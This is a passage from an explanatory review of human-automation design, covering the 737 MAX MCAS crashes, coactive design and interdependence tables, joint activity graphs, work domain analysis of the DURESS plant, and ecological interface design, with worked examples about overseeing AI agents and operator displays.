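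| Turn off the stabiliser's motor with the cutout switches | Stopped MCAS | The pilots lost electric trim too and had to turn a wheel by hand |

Pulling back on the control column normally interrupted automatic nose-down trim on a 737. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, since MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Boeing also assumed that pilots who used the trim switches would bring the aircraft fully back into trim before MCAS could act again.

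The Lion Air crew countered MCAS repeatedly and extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same false reading. The captain noticed the automatic movement and turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned it off again. That crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. The controls could therefore be enough for a crew that recognised what was happening, which suggests that the Lion Air accident was largely a failure of observability.

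The Ethiopian crew's difficulty had more to do with directability. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already described the effects of a false reading and instructed pilots to leave the motor off. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash, so the motor was probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the engines were still at take-off thrust, and opposing MCAS with the column or electric trim eventually became impossible. The pilots needed to stop the automatic movement while keeping their own electric trim, but the cutout switches turned off both.

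Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the shaking control column or the conflicting readings, so the problem was much easier for the test pilots to recognise. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

The redesign made corrections persist. Shepardson (2019) reported an FAA official's account that the new version could not operate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could otherwise operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reported that Indonesian investigators had listed nine factors contributing to the first crash, so design was not its only cause. For instance, a replacement sensor had an error of 21 degrees that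 the installation test did not detect.

### Steering AI agents during a task

Corrections to AI agents can also fail to last. In one case, a person had to repeat an instruction to GPT-4.1 from one puzzle to the next. If users have to repeat each correction, directing an agent takes more work as the job gets longer.

People can correct a plan before the agent starts, or intervene while it works. But He, Demartini and Gadiraju found that a poor plan can look plausible, so being able to edit it doesn't help people who don't notice its flaws.

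Reviewing plans also takes time on every job, including those that would have gone well anyway. Suppose a person spends three minutes reviewing each of ten plans and catches a mistake in one of them. The reviews are worthwhile only if the mistake would have taken more than half an hour to fix. That would easily be true of a payment to the wrong account, but probably not of a badly formatted table.

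Going back to the point where the agent went wrong can take less time than starting again. People who tested the debugging tool by Epperson and colleagues valued this ability, although we cannot tell from their opinions how much time it saved. Resetting the conversation also does not undo the agents' actions elsewhere. If an agent has emailed a customer, the developer can delete the message from the agent's history, but the customer still has it. For steps like this, a permission rule set in advance is more useful than a reset.

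### Doubts about intervening

**Intervention can make things worse.** A person may redirect a machine that was right, as with the sceptical user who rejected good advice. Let *q* be the chance that the machine really is going wrong when someone steps in. The correction saves *g* minutes if it is needed and wastes *h* minutes if it is not, and making it takes *c* minutes. Intervening pays on average if

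*qg* > (1 − *q*)*h* + *c*

With *g* = 60, *h* = 30 and *c* = 5, the person should be at least 39% sure something is wrong before intervening. If an unnecessary correction is easy to undo, so that *h* is only 5, the threshold falls to about 15%. Designers can therefore reduce the harm from mistaken interventions without discouraging people from intervening. Both thresholds assume that a necessary correction succeeds, which is less likely when the person is rushed.

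**People may not have time to intervene.** MCAS could move the stabiliser for about ten seconds and start again five seconds after the pilots finished correcting it. Many automated systems act much faster, and people can direct these only in advance, through policies and limits, or between runs. The redesigned MCAS took this approach, since the limit on repeated operation did not depend on a pilot's reaction. Limits set in advance protect only against problems that somebody foresaw, so a fast machine that can do serious damage in unforeseen ways needs to be made slower or given less power, not just made more directable.

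**People may not know enough to direct well.** Bainbridge's operators lost skill by watching, and some of the company commanders misunderstood tactics. Better controls do not solve this. But a supervisor often knows something useful without being able to do the machine's job. Myers and Morley assumed that their agents already knew how to do their tasks, and wanted the supervisor to add preferences and wider experience. The shop's developer may know less than the agent about moving databases, but she knows about the sale. She can safely tell it to leave the orders until two, and should probably let it choose the batch size.

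## Coactive design: deriving requirements from interdependence

The shop's developer needed control over when the agent moved the orders, but she could let it choose the batch size. Designers have to make many such choices in advance, because a system that shows everything and lets people adjust everything would take too long to build and require too much attention to use. Coactive design is a method for making these choices. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) made interdependence central to it, and Johnson and colleagues published a full procedure in 2014.

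They thought existing advice on teamwork, such as having clear roles and communicating well, was sensible but of little use to an engineer writing control software. Dividing tasks between people and machines was easier to implement, but it ignored how one party's work depends on another's.

### Required and opportunistic interdependence

Johnson and colleagues begin by defining capacity as everything a party needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot that knows where the refrigerator is and how to open it still lacks the capacity to fetch a drink if its battery is nearly flat. A party that lacks any part of that capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the "set of complementary relationships" that the parties use to manage dependencies in a joint activity. They must be complementary because, as Johnson and Vera put it, one party can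 only give if the other can take. For example, an operator's advice doesn't help a robot that has no way to receive it.

Some of these relationships are "hard", or required for the activity to succeed. Others are "soft", or opportunistic, meaning that they help but the activity could succeed without them. The developer's agent has no way to find out about the midnight sale, so she has to tell it. It can guess which of two duplicate customer records is current, but it will make fewer mistakes if she answers a question about them.

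Designers soon notice when a required relationship is missing, because the system does not work without it, but they can easily overlook a missing opportunistic one, because the system may still work in a demonstration. Johnson and colleagues suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage opportunistic relationships, though they did not measure this.

Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog gains a way to avoid obstacles but then has to tell the dog where to go. A robot that asks for advice needs someone available to answer. In a system that Terry Fong built in 2001, the robot sent its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so the operator's help was opportunistic.

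### Interdependence analysis

The analysts start with an ordinary breakdown of the task into steps and list the capacities each step needs. For each step, they then consider each party in turn as the performer, with the others as possible helpers, and rate everyone using four colours.

| Colour | Performer | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
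| Orange | Can do only part of it | Has to help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Suppose a robot has to close a valve in a damaged plant while its operator, in a van outside, watches live video with a half-second delay. The ratings below are invented. A dash means the performer cannot do the step, so there is nothing to help with.

| Step | Capacity needed | Robot performs | Operator helps | Operator performs | Robot helps |
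|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the valve | Keep its balance | Green | Red | Red | – |
| Choose the valve | Recognise the right one | Red | – | Green | Red |
| Place the hand | Judge its position | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Check the grip | Tell whether it is secure | Red | – | Yellow | Yellow |
| Turn the wheel | Make several full turns | Orange | Orange | Red | – |
| Stop turning | Know when the valve is closed | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |

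Neither the robot nor the operator can do this job alone. The robot cannot recognise the valve or check its grip, so the operator has to choose the valve. The delay makes it impossible to balance the robot from the van, so the robot has to handle the walking. Turning the wheel requires both of them, because the robot's wrist can make only one turn before someone has to choose a new grip. Either can place the hand, but not reliably, so it is worth supporting both ways and letting one party try when the other fails.

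The analysts then work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. For the operator to check the grip, the screen has to show the fingers and the wheel from an angle that the hand does not block. The robot has to pause every time it closes its hand, so that the operator can rely on having time to look. The operator also needs a way to shift the fingers or make the robot let go. The robot needs a clear signal to continue and a rule for what to do if the connection fails. Johnson and colleagues want only as much observability, predictability and directability as the chosen relationships require.

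Designers have to choose how to meet these requirements, because the table does not specify it. They might use a second camera or a computer model of the scene, and one feature may meet several requirements. After adding a feature, they have to check the table again, because a change to one step can remove the help that another step relied on.

### The robotics competitions

The Florida institute used the method in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to develop robots for disaster response. In the first phase, held in simulation in 2013, each team remotely controlled a humanoid robot in three tasks: walking over mud, hills and debris; attaching a hose to a spigot and opening a valve; and driving a car. Each task had five versions, and teams had 30 minutes for each version. To encourage autonomy, DARPA limited the bandwidth and imposed a communication delay of at least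 half a second.

The Florida team came first of 26, with 52 of 60 possible points. The next two teams had 39 and 34. Its robot fell 12 times, as did the runner-up's, so falls do not explain the gap between them. Among the nine teams in the published results, it ranked third for saving time and fourth for saving bandwidth. The team had accepted in advance that teamwork would use more bandwidth, a coordination cost.

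The analysis helped the team decide which software to build. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team wrote no software for that, which saved effort in a project that lasted only nine months. Because of the delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put a large effort into the walking software.

The robot still needed to know where the hose was. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one on the screen, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to walk. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the operator saw the virtual hose slide away from the real one and dragged it back. This happened 34 times over the five hose runs.

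The operator gave 99% of the commands for the robot's arms through a virtual arm that turned red when a position was out of reach. The other 1% controlled individual joints directly. A designer who kept only the most-used features would have removed direct joint control, but the team reckoned that they would have failed three of the five runs without it.

The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The robot could not tell whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during playback. After many failures, the team changed the script to run one step at a time and show the operator the next step. The operator could now spot a mistake before it happened, but could only abort and write a new script. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

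In the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered from all eight. A calculation with invented numbers shows why recovery matters. If each of six steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 74% of the time. If the operator notices every failure and the robot can retry each failed step once, the sequence succeeds 98.5% of the time, or 93% if the operator notices only four failures in five. This assumes that the robot can try again after a failed step, which it could not do after falling down the stairs.

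The next phases used real robots. Matthew Johnson and his teammates came second at the trials, which had eight tasks, and second again at the 2015 finals. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team placed first or second in every phase. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA challenge lessons feed new projects*, only three of the 23 robots at the finals completed all eight tasks within the hour.

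These results are excellent, but they cannot isolate the effect of the method because the teams also differed in their engineers, walking software and much else. Johnson and colleagues say that a creative designer could have invented the same features without coactive design. Similar designs did appear elsewhere. The Robot Report described the Florida system as a sliding scale of autonomy that let the operator take over when the robot was stuck. It also reported that the leader of the third-placed Carnegie Mellon team said his team had used a similar approach.

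A comparison across teams gives somewhat better evidence. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, correlated each team's way of working with its task attempts, times and critical incidents. They concluded that a combination of features helped, including a balance between the operator's capabilities and the robot's, and displays that combined data from several sensors and could show it from different viewpoints. This supports the kind of system that the Florida team built, but gives less support to the table, since a team could build such a system without it, and stronger teams may have had both better displays and better robots.

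### More autonomy without more support

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had already tested the idea behind the method in a controlled experiment, described in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*. They had 24 students play a computer game with a software agent. Each pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in.

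Every student played once at each of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered each of the agent's movements. The second level combined some movements into single commands. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour. At the highest, the agent needed one command and then decided everything itself. The agent carried out its tasks without mistakes at every level, but the researchers deliberately left out all support for coordination except a report when the agent finished a task.

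The students found the agent less demanding as its autonomy increased, but harder to know what it was doing and would do next. At the highest level of autonomy, the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often than at any other level, and the two players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour. Players lost five of the experiment's ten lost blocks at this level. When the students were asked which team had performed best, 63% chose the third level and 17% chose the highest.

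The time the pairs took did not differ significantly between levels (*p* = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but this would have been true of about 75% even if all four levels had been equally fast.

The experiment shows that a more autonomous agent can take work off a person without making the pair detectably faster. It does not show that autonomy slowed them down. It also does not show that better support would have helped, because no condition included it. The obvious test would be to compare the fully autonomous agent with an otherwise identical one that also sends a message such as "I'm getting the red block".

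### Judgement and size

**The ratings are judgements**, and one colour can cover large differences in reliability. Yellow includes both a robot that places its hand correctly 99% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. Over six such steps, the first would complete the sequence 94% of the time and the second 26%. Analysts can replace the colours with measured rates when these are available, but early in a project there is often no robot to measure.

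Ratings also go out of date. Johnson and colleagues expected the table to change as the design developed, since a new camera view can change an operator's rating from red to green. A change to the model behind an AI agent can alter a rating too.

A table includes only the capacities that somebody thought to list, and designers can still make a choice that the table shows to be risky. The method's inventors also built the script that gave the operator no chance to check the grasp. Their analysis explained the failure clearly, but they learned how brittle the script was by running it.

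The table grows quickly. If a task needs *n* capacities and there are *k* parties, rating everyone as performer and as helper takes up to *nk*² judgements. The valve example needs at most 24, but an operator with four different robots and a task that needs 60 capacities would require 1,500. If the four robots are alike, analysts can give them a single column as one role. This reduces the total to 240, but the analysts may miss ways one robot could help another. Different conditions also add judgements, because an operator who can recognise a valve in daylight may not be able to in smoke.

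Johnson and colleagues argue that the analysis saves effort by directing it where it will improve performance most. This is plausible for a robot that must work in a disaster, but a small tool with one user may not need a table. A fair test would give comparable groups of engineers the same robot, task and deadline, and have only some of the groups use the method.

### Joint activity graphs

The table helps designers before a system runs, but who should help whom may change while people and machines are working. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), also from the Florida institute, addresses this with joint activity graphs, which describe shared work in a form that software can use as the work proceeds. Each activity in a graph has five parts:

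(*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*)

For a given activity, *J* is the set of smaller activities it contains, *I* its inputs and *O* its outputs. The bindings *B* specify which outputs feed which inputs, and the synthesis function *s* determines how the results combine. Going to lunch, for example, consists of eating and paying. If *s* is "and", both have to succeed. If *s* is "or", eating without paying also counts as successfully going to lunch.

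In the valve example, choosing the valve produces a location, and placing the hand takes that location as an input. If the location turns out to be wrong, the graph shows who needs to know. Information is relevant to an activity in progress if it matches an input to that activity, or to an earlier one whose output the activity uses, directly or through other activities. A party turning a different valve does not need the message. This gives a machine a definite rule for sharing information, whereas the Basic Compact gives only a general commitment to repair gaps in common ground. The rule works only for information that the designers made an input, so a correction could not reach a location they had fixed in the software.

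The graph does not specify who does each part. A separate program, the engine, tracks who is taking part in what and applies a strategy to choose among the options. The researchers tested this in a version of capture the flag with drones and mines. The drones carried the mines into position, tried to take the other team's flag and could disable an opposing drone by outnumbering it. Most games were simulated, but a few smaller ones used real machines.

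Teams of five to 23 machines all used the same graph. When a drone going for the flag was disabled, another detected that the job was unfilled and took over. When two drones chose the same mine, they detected the conflict and one switched to another mine. The paper reports that these teams did at least as well as centrally controlled ones and coped better with broken communications and lost members.

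Switching tasks also caused a failure. A drone carrying a mine detected that the flag needed attention and went to get it. The drone kept trying to pick up the flag but could not, because it was still holding the mine. The researchers concluded that designers have to specify how a machine should interrupt an activity, including what it must put down first.

All the players were machines, so the games did not test coordination with people. The engine can propose an action to a person, who can accept it, reject it or make a counterproposal, but this brings back the extra coordination that asking requires. In a separate project, the researchers had some early success using the graphs to model human search-and-rescue teams. They wanted software to follow what each person was doing, predict mistakes and help repair common ground. Tracking people is harder than tracking drones because a drone can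 report which activity it has joined, while software has to infer a person's activity from their behavior.

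## Work domain analysis: describing what is being controlled

Interdependence tables and joint activity graphs both start from a list of activities, so they cover only work that a designer expected. Jens Rasmussen wanted a description that would still help when something unexpected happened. Work domain analysis, the method he developed at Risø, describes the thing being controlled, including its purposes and physical constraints. It does not specify the steps of the work or who carries them out.

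Rasmussen's reason was that operators face their hardest problems when no procedure applies. Automation runs a plant on ordinary days, and written procedures cover the faults that designers foresaw. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) pointed out in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that operators have to work out a response to any other fault from their understanding of the plant. A conventional task analysis does not help them much, because it identifies a single sequence of actions for each task. A display designed around that sequence may even hinder an operator who needs a different one.

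Alice's written directions would get Bob home from a party unless a road was closed. A map would let him find another route, but on most nights it would be slower to use than the directions.

### The abstraction hierarchy

The analysis produces an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same work domain on several levels, usually five. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrated it with DURESS, a simulated plant that researchers use in experiments. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, can supply two reservoirs, each with a heater. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while releasing as much water from each as outside users demand.

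| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Meet both demands for water, at 40°C and 20°C |
| Abstract function | The laws or priorities that govern it | The balance of mass and the balance of energy in each reservoir |
| Generalised function | Processes, whatever equipment performs them | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water |
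| Physical function | What the components do, and their settings | Six valves, two pumps, two heaters, two reservoirs |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The layout of the pipes and tanks |

An analyst can start at any level and find the reason for something on the level above and the means of doing it on the level below. For example, the plant heats the water to supply the energy that keeps the reservoir at 40°C (the reason), and does so with an electric heater or other equipment (the means). One item can have several links in each direction. A stream of cold water, for instance, adds to the volume of a reservoir and also cools it.

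Every level of the hierarchy describes the whole plant, so moving down a level is different from looking at a smaller part. Analysts treat the division of the plant into parts as a second dimension. At the level of physical function, for example, they can describe a stream of water as one unit or as three valves and a pump.

The levels let an operator avoid most of the detail. If a reservoir is too cold but its volume has not changed, the operator can check the energy balance, then the heater and the incoming water, and ignore the rest of the plant.

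### A leak in DURESS

Suppose that the water in a reservoir is well mixed and loses no heat through the walls. Its volume *V* and its heat energy *E* then change according to

d*V*/d*t* = (*F* − *D*)/ρ

d*E*/d*t* = *cFT*₀ + *H* − *cDT*

Here *F* and *D* are the masses of water flowing in and out each second, ρ is the density of water, and *c* is its specific heat. *T*₀ is the temperature of the incoming water, and *H* is the heater's power. The reservoir's temperature is *T* = *E*/(ρ*cV*), with energy measured relative to water at 0°C.

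In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reservoir holds 3,000 litres of water at 40°C. Water enters at 10°C and 5 kg a second, and leaves at the same rate. The incoming water brings in 210 kW of heat, the heater adds 630 kW, and the outgoing water carries away 840 kW, so the volume and temperature stay constant. Then the reservoir starts to leak half a kilogram, or about half a litre, every second.

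| Reading | Before the leak | Ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | On | On |
| Flow in | 5 kg/s | 5 kg/s |
| Flow out through the valve | 5 kg/s | 5 kg/s |
| Heater | 630 kW | 630 kW |
| Temperature | 40°C | 40°C |
| Volume | 3,000 litres | 2,700 litres |

None of these readings is abnormal by itself. A reservoir may well hold 2,700 litres, and the temperature stays at 40°C because the leak removes water and heat in the same proportion. Users still get all the water they want, so the plant is achieving both its purposes. But the volume should not change when equal amounts flow in and out, and it has fallen by 300 litres. If nobody acts, the reservoir will run dry 100 minutes after the leak began, with the heater still on, which damages it.

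The operator can tell from the balance that something is wrong, but not what. A faulty volume gauge or outlet meter could produce the same readings. The operator can rule out a faulty inlet meter, because if only 4.5 kg of cold water were entering each second, the reservoir would be warming by about 0.3°C a minute. If each flow meter may be wrong by 2%, the difference between the two flows may be wrong by 0.2 kg a second, so the balance cannot reliably detect a smaller leak.

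The hierarchy also helps operators anticipate side effects. An operator who raises the inflow to 6 kg a second to refill a reservoir will cool the water by about 0.6°C a minute at first. Adding cold water lowers the temperature under any design, but the two reservoirs affect each other only because the designers let them share streams. Separate streams would prevent this, but then a blocked pump would leave one reservoir without water. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment with a similar plant in which, after 12 trials, most people had learned to settle the volume before the temperature.

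Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that an analyst might leave out a property that a fault makes important, but argued that conservation laws hold in any fault and that the plant's design limits what operators can do about it. The first argument is convincing, because a hole in the reservoir would show up in the mass balance even though the model doesn't include one. The second is weaker, because an operator could top up the reservoir with a fire hose that no analyst had thought to include.

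### Cognitive work analysis

Work domain analysis is the first phase of cognitive work analysis, a framework that Rasmussen and his colleagues developed and Vicente set out in a 1999 textbook. It has four other phases:

- Control task analysis identifies what recurring situations require, such as filling and heating the reservoirs at start-up, whoever does it.
- Strategies analysis compares different ways of doing a task, such as supplying both reservoirs from one stream or from two.
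- Social organisation and cooperation analysis examines how people and machines could divide the work and coordinate it.
- Worker competencies analysis identifies the knowledge and skills that people will need.

Unlike work domain analysts, Hollnagel and Woods start with what a joint cognitive system does. According to Sanderson, Woods and his colleagues call their method cognitive task analysis. They study practitioners at work and look for patterns that recur in very different industries. Researchers in this tradition compared how crews in the Boeing 747 simulator stayed in control after the bird strike. A work domain analyst would begin with the limits that thrust, speed and height placed on where the damaged aircraft could go, which were the same for every crew.

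*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) argues for starting with the domain, because observers can record only what has already happened, with the equipment people have now. Hutchins, for example, described step by step how a navigation team fixed its ship's position, but that description does not fit another occasion he saw, when the gyrocompass failed and the team reorganised its work. A system designed from the description alone might support only the normal routine. The paper adds that Hollnagel and Woods's followers have had trouble turning their patterns of work into designs.

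However, a model of the process omits useful things that observers notice. The anaesthetists coped by laying out their syringes as reminders, which no description of a patient's circulation would include. Designers therefore need to watch people as well, but there may be nobody to watch when a machine is new. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, used work domain analysis to assess the risks of an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence. They could not observe anyone working with it, and nobody can yet check their predictions.

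### Where the automation belongs

If a computer opens the valves in DURESS, an analyst has to decide whether the computer is part of the work domain. On Vicente and Rasmussen's account it is not, because their hierarchy contains no controller of any kind. The practical advantage is that the model remains correct when engineers replace the computer, because the same balances apply to the water whether a person or a computer controls it.

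Zhang and Lintern (2024), in *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, included the driver and the automation in their model of a car in city traffic. They first modelled manual driving, with the driver's senses and limbs among the physical resources. They then replaced some of these with automation, as carmakers have done. One version covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, and another covers cars that need no supervision under specified conditions.

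Zhang and Lintern used the links between levels to examine whether the automation serves the values commonly cited for it, such as safety, efficiency and the chance to do something else while travelling. They concluded that it does not clearly do so. They also found less obvious connections between what the driver does and what the car does. Even in a manual car, route information helps with more than planning, because a driver who knows that an exit is coming can change lanes in time.

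A model like this is better at finding gaps in a design than at showing that the design works. If nothing in the car supports a value, the car cannot provide it, but a link in the model between a sensor and safety does not show that the sensor prevents accidents. Zhang and Lintern checked their models against accident reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board. They also used their own experience as drivers to supply information missing from the manufacturers' documents, so other analysts might draw some of the links differently.

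Suppose that one automatic controller keeps the volume of the reservoir constant and another keeps its temperature constant. When the leak starts, the first raises the inflow to 5.5 kg a second and the second raises the heater's power to 693 kW, so neither volume nor temperature changes. This is silent compensation, as with the autopilot and the ice. A model without the controllers still reveals the leak, because more water is entering than leaving and the volume is not rising. But it does not explain why the inlet valve opened by itself, or how much further the controller can open it.

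An operator needs both kinds of information, which is a good reason to model the process and its controllers separately and then connect the models. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, presents one way to do this, in which each control problem gets its own abstraction hierarchy and the hierarchies are nested. For a small drone, the problems range from keeping it in the air to completing a mission. The analyst can then trace how automating the flying changes the work of the person in charge of the mission. The drawback is having to build and maintain several models instead of one.

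Researchers have recently placed AI systems in the hierarchy to find out what people will have to do. In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) studied a team of people and an AI agent in highway maintenance. They placed the agent at the levels of physical and generalised function, from which it influenced the values of the whole system. They concluded that the agent was not simply a tool and that introducing it would create new work. Highway engineers might have to confirm its schedule, for instance, and coordinate with traffic managers about it. *Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes that analysts also mark where an agent chooses an action and where it identifies the consequences. An experienced manager might have predicted the need to check the schedule without the hierarchy,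 so the method would be more impressive if it revealed tasks that managers had missed.

### Systems that run on intentions

The mass balance exposes a leak because water is conserved. Most of what matters in hospitals and command posts follows no such law. A surgeon may postpone an operation because a sicker patient has arrived, and a commander may change the objective. It is therefore not obvious what an analyst should put at the level of abstract function in these settings.

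The usual reply is that values and priorities take the place of physical laws, as they do in the driving model. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* gives the invented example of an ambulance service with two patients, one with a broken leg and one having a heart attack. A machine assigns the nearest ambulance to the first patient and the nearest ambulance with a crew qualified to perform resuscitation to the second. A dispatcher notices that the ambulance meant for the broken leg is closer to the heart attack patient than the qualified crew is, and sends both ambulances there so that someone can help until the qualified crew arrives. This decision makes sense only because a heart attack takes priority over a broken leg, so the model should include that priority as well as the roads.

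This reply partly succeeds. Priorities do limit what a dispatcher can reasonably do, and the hierarchy can show which resources serve them. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) uses five levels to organise findings about how children use conversational agents, a subject with no energy balance. But people can reinterpret a priority or trade it against another, which they cannot do with a conservation law. If half a litre of water disappears every second, either the plant or a meter is faulty. If the patient with the broken leg waits an hour, we cannot tell from the model whether the dispatcher made a mistake or a sensible choice.

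Some balances do apply outside physics. If a ward starts the day with 30 patients, admits eight and discharges six, it should have 32. If the nurses count 31, either a patient is missing or the paperwork is wrong. Similar counts work for units of blood, ambulances and money. The developer uses the same kind of balance when counting the shop's customer records to find the 300 that the agent skipped. The count works even if nobody expected an agent to skip records. It would not reveal a record that the agent had copied with the wrong address, just as counting the patients on a ward does not show whether they are getting the right drugs.

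## Ecological interface design

An operator whose control panel has one gauge per sensor can find the leak in DURESS only by thinking to check the mass balance and then doing the arithmetic. An ecological interface shows the constraints of the process, so the operator can see that water is missing without calculating it.

To show the problem with giving each sensor its own gauge, Vicente and Rasmussen imagined tying a shoe by remote control. The person types commands to two robot arms and watches 15 gauges, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. This would be extremely hard, and a broken lace would be difficult to notice. The word "ecological" refers to the work of the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, such as whether they can sit on an object. Operators cannot see a reactor's energy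 balance by looking at the reactor, so the display has to make it visible.

### Three kinds of control

*Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) bases the approach on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of control. Skill-based control is practised movement that a person adjusts continuously, like steering a car round a bend. In rule-based control, a person recognises a familiar cue and does what usually works. In knowledge-based control, a person reasons from an understanding of how the system works because no rule fits. An operator can use the same water level for all three kinds of control, and each kind has its own design principle.

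| Control | How the operator uses the water level | Design principle |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Watches it while adjusting a valve | Let people act directly on the display |
| Rule-based | Closes the valve because the reservoir is nearly full | Give each constraint of the process its own consistent visual cue |
| Knowledge-based | Works out where the missing water went | Show every level of the abstraction hierarchy |

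The principle for rule-based control is the least obvious. On a conventional panel, operators learn cues that are usually right. A falling level normally means users are taking more water than the pump supplies, so the operator opens the inlet valve. During a leak, this rule sends more water into a damaged reservoir. If the cue shows the water balance itself, the operator can learn to look for a leak or a faulty meter when the level falls even though the flows are equal.

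Vicente and Rasmussen wanted a display to support all three kinds of control without forcing people to use a more demanding kind than the task needs. Reasoning is slow and prone to error, so people should be able to do ordinary work by looking and acting. The two aims may conflict, because a display that is quick to read could be hard to reason with. If they do, Vicente and Rasmussen would give up some ease of reading, since people need to reason when the danger is greatest.

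### Drawing the mass balance

The mass balance for a reservoir is

d*V*/d*t* = (*F* − *D*)/ρ

The designer turns this equation into a shape by drawing the inflow *F* as a horizontal bar and the outflow *D* as another bar below it, with their left ends aligned. A line joins their right ends. If the vertical distance between the bars represents the water's density ρ, the line leans by (*F* − *D*)/ρ for each unit of height, which is the rate at which the volume should be changing. A level beside the shape rises and falls to show the volume.

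The result looks like a funnel. When the top is wider than the bottom, more water is entering than leaving, and the level should rise. When the line is upright, the level should stay where it is.

Suppose that 5 litres of water enter and leave every second, and a pump fault then cuts the inflow to 3 litres. The top bar shrinks at once and the line tilts. Before the level has noticeably changed, the operator can see that the reservoir is losing 2 litres a second. Neither flow meter detects a leak of half a litre a second, so the line stays upright while the level falls. This contradiction takes longer to appear. If 3,000 litres fill a scale 15 cm tall, the level drops only 1.5 mm in the first minute and 6 mm in the first four, so a busy operator could easily miss the start of the leak.

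The display also shows how volume, energy and temperature are related. A horizontal line runs from the energy level to a diagonal, which reflects it down onto the temperature scale. The diagonal gets steeper as the volume increases, so adding cold water visibly moves the temperature away from its target. During the leak, the temperature line stays at 40°C, but the operator can see that both the energy and volume levels have moved.

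Operators adjust a valve by dragging a marker on its scale. This allows skill-based control, but only of individual components. An operator cannot drag the energy balance to a new position and have the computer find suitable valve and heater settings. Vicente and Rasmussen considered such a feature desirable but difficult, because one component often affects several balances.

### From DURESS to nuclear control rooms

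Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente compared two DURESS displays over six months. The conventional display was a diagram of the pipes and equipment with their settings. The ecological display added functional information, including flow rates and balances. In *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, participants started the plant, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end, the participants switched displays.

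Three participants used the ecological display and three used the conventional one. In normal running, both groups took about the same time on average, but those with the conventional display were less consistent. When faults occurred, people with the ecological display generally detected them faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. However, individuals differed a great deal, and one unusually able person can change the result in a group of three.

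The ecological display also contained more information than the other display, so the experiment could not show whether the shapes helped or whether any display with flow rates would have done as well. Critics have often complained that ecological displays are tested against weak alternatives. Other experiments partly address this complaint. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, describe one in which Catherine Burns varied how closely a display brought related items together in space and time. People detected faults fastest using a display with little integration, but they diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately using the most integrated display, which contained no extra data. A simple display or an alarm may therefore be better for an operator who only needs to know that something is wrong.

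In a 2002 review of the research, Vicente concluded that ecological interface design improved performance on problem-solving tasks compared with the displays industry was using. But nobody had yet tested it on professionals in a full-scale simulator.

Burns and her colleagues later tested ecological displays with six licensed crews, each made up of a reactor operator and a turbine operator, from a nuclear plant identical to the simulated one. They compared the displays with traditional ones and with advanced displays designed around users' needs, which was a harder test than the DURESS diagram. The ecological displays improved operators' awareness of the situation in scenarios that had no procedure, mainly while they were detecting the problem, but brought no comparable benefit when a procedure applied. Rasmussen's theory predicts this result, which also means that a plant should not expect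 much improvement on ordinary days. Awareness is only part of performance, though, since an operator can understand a fault and still respond badly.

### The space of safe actions

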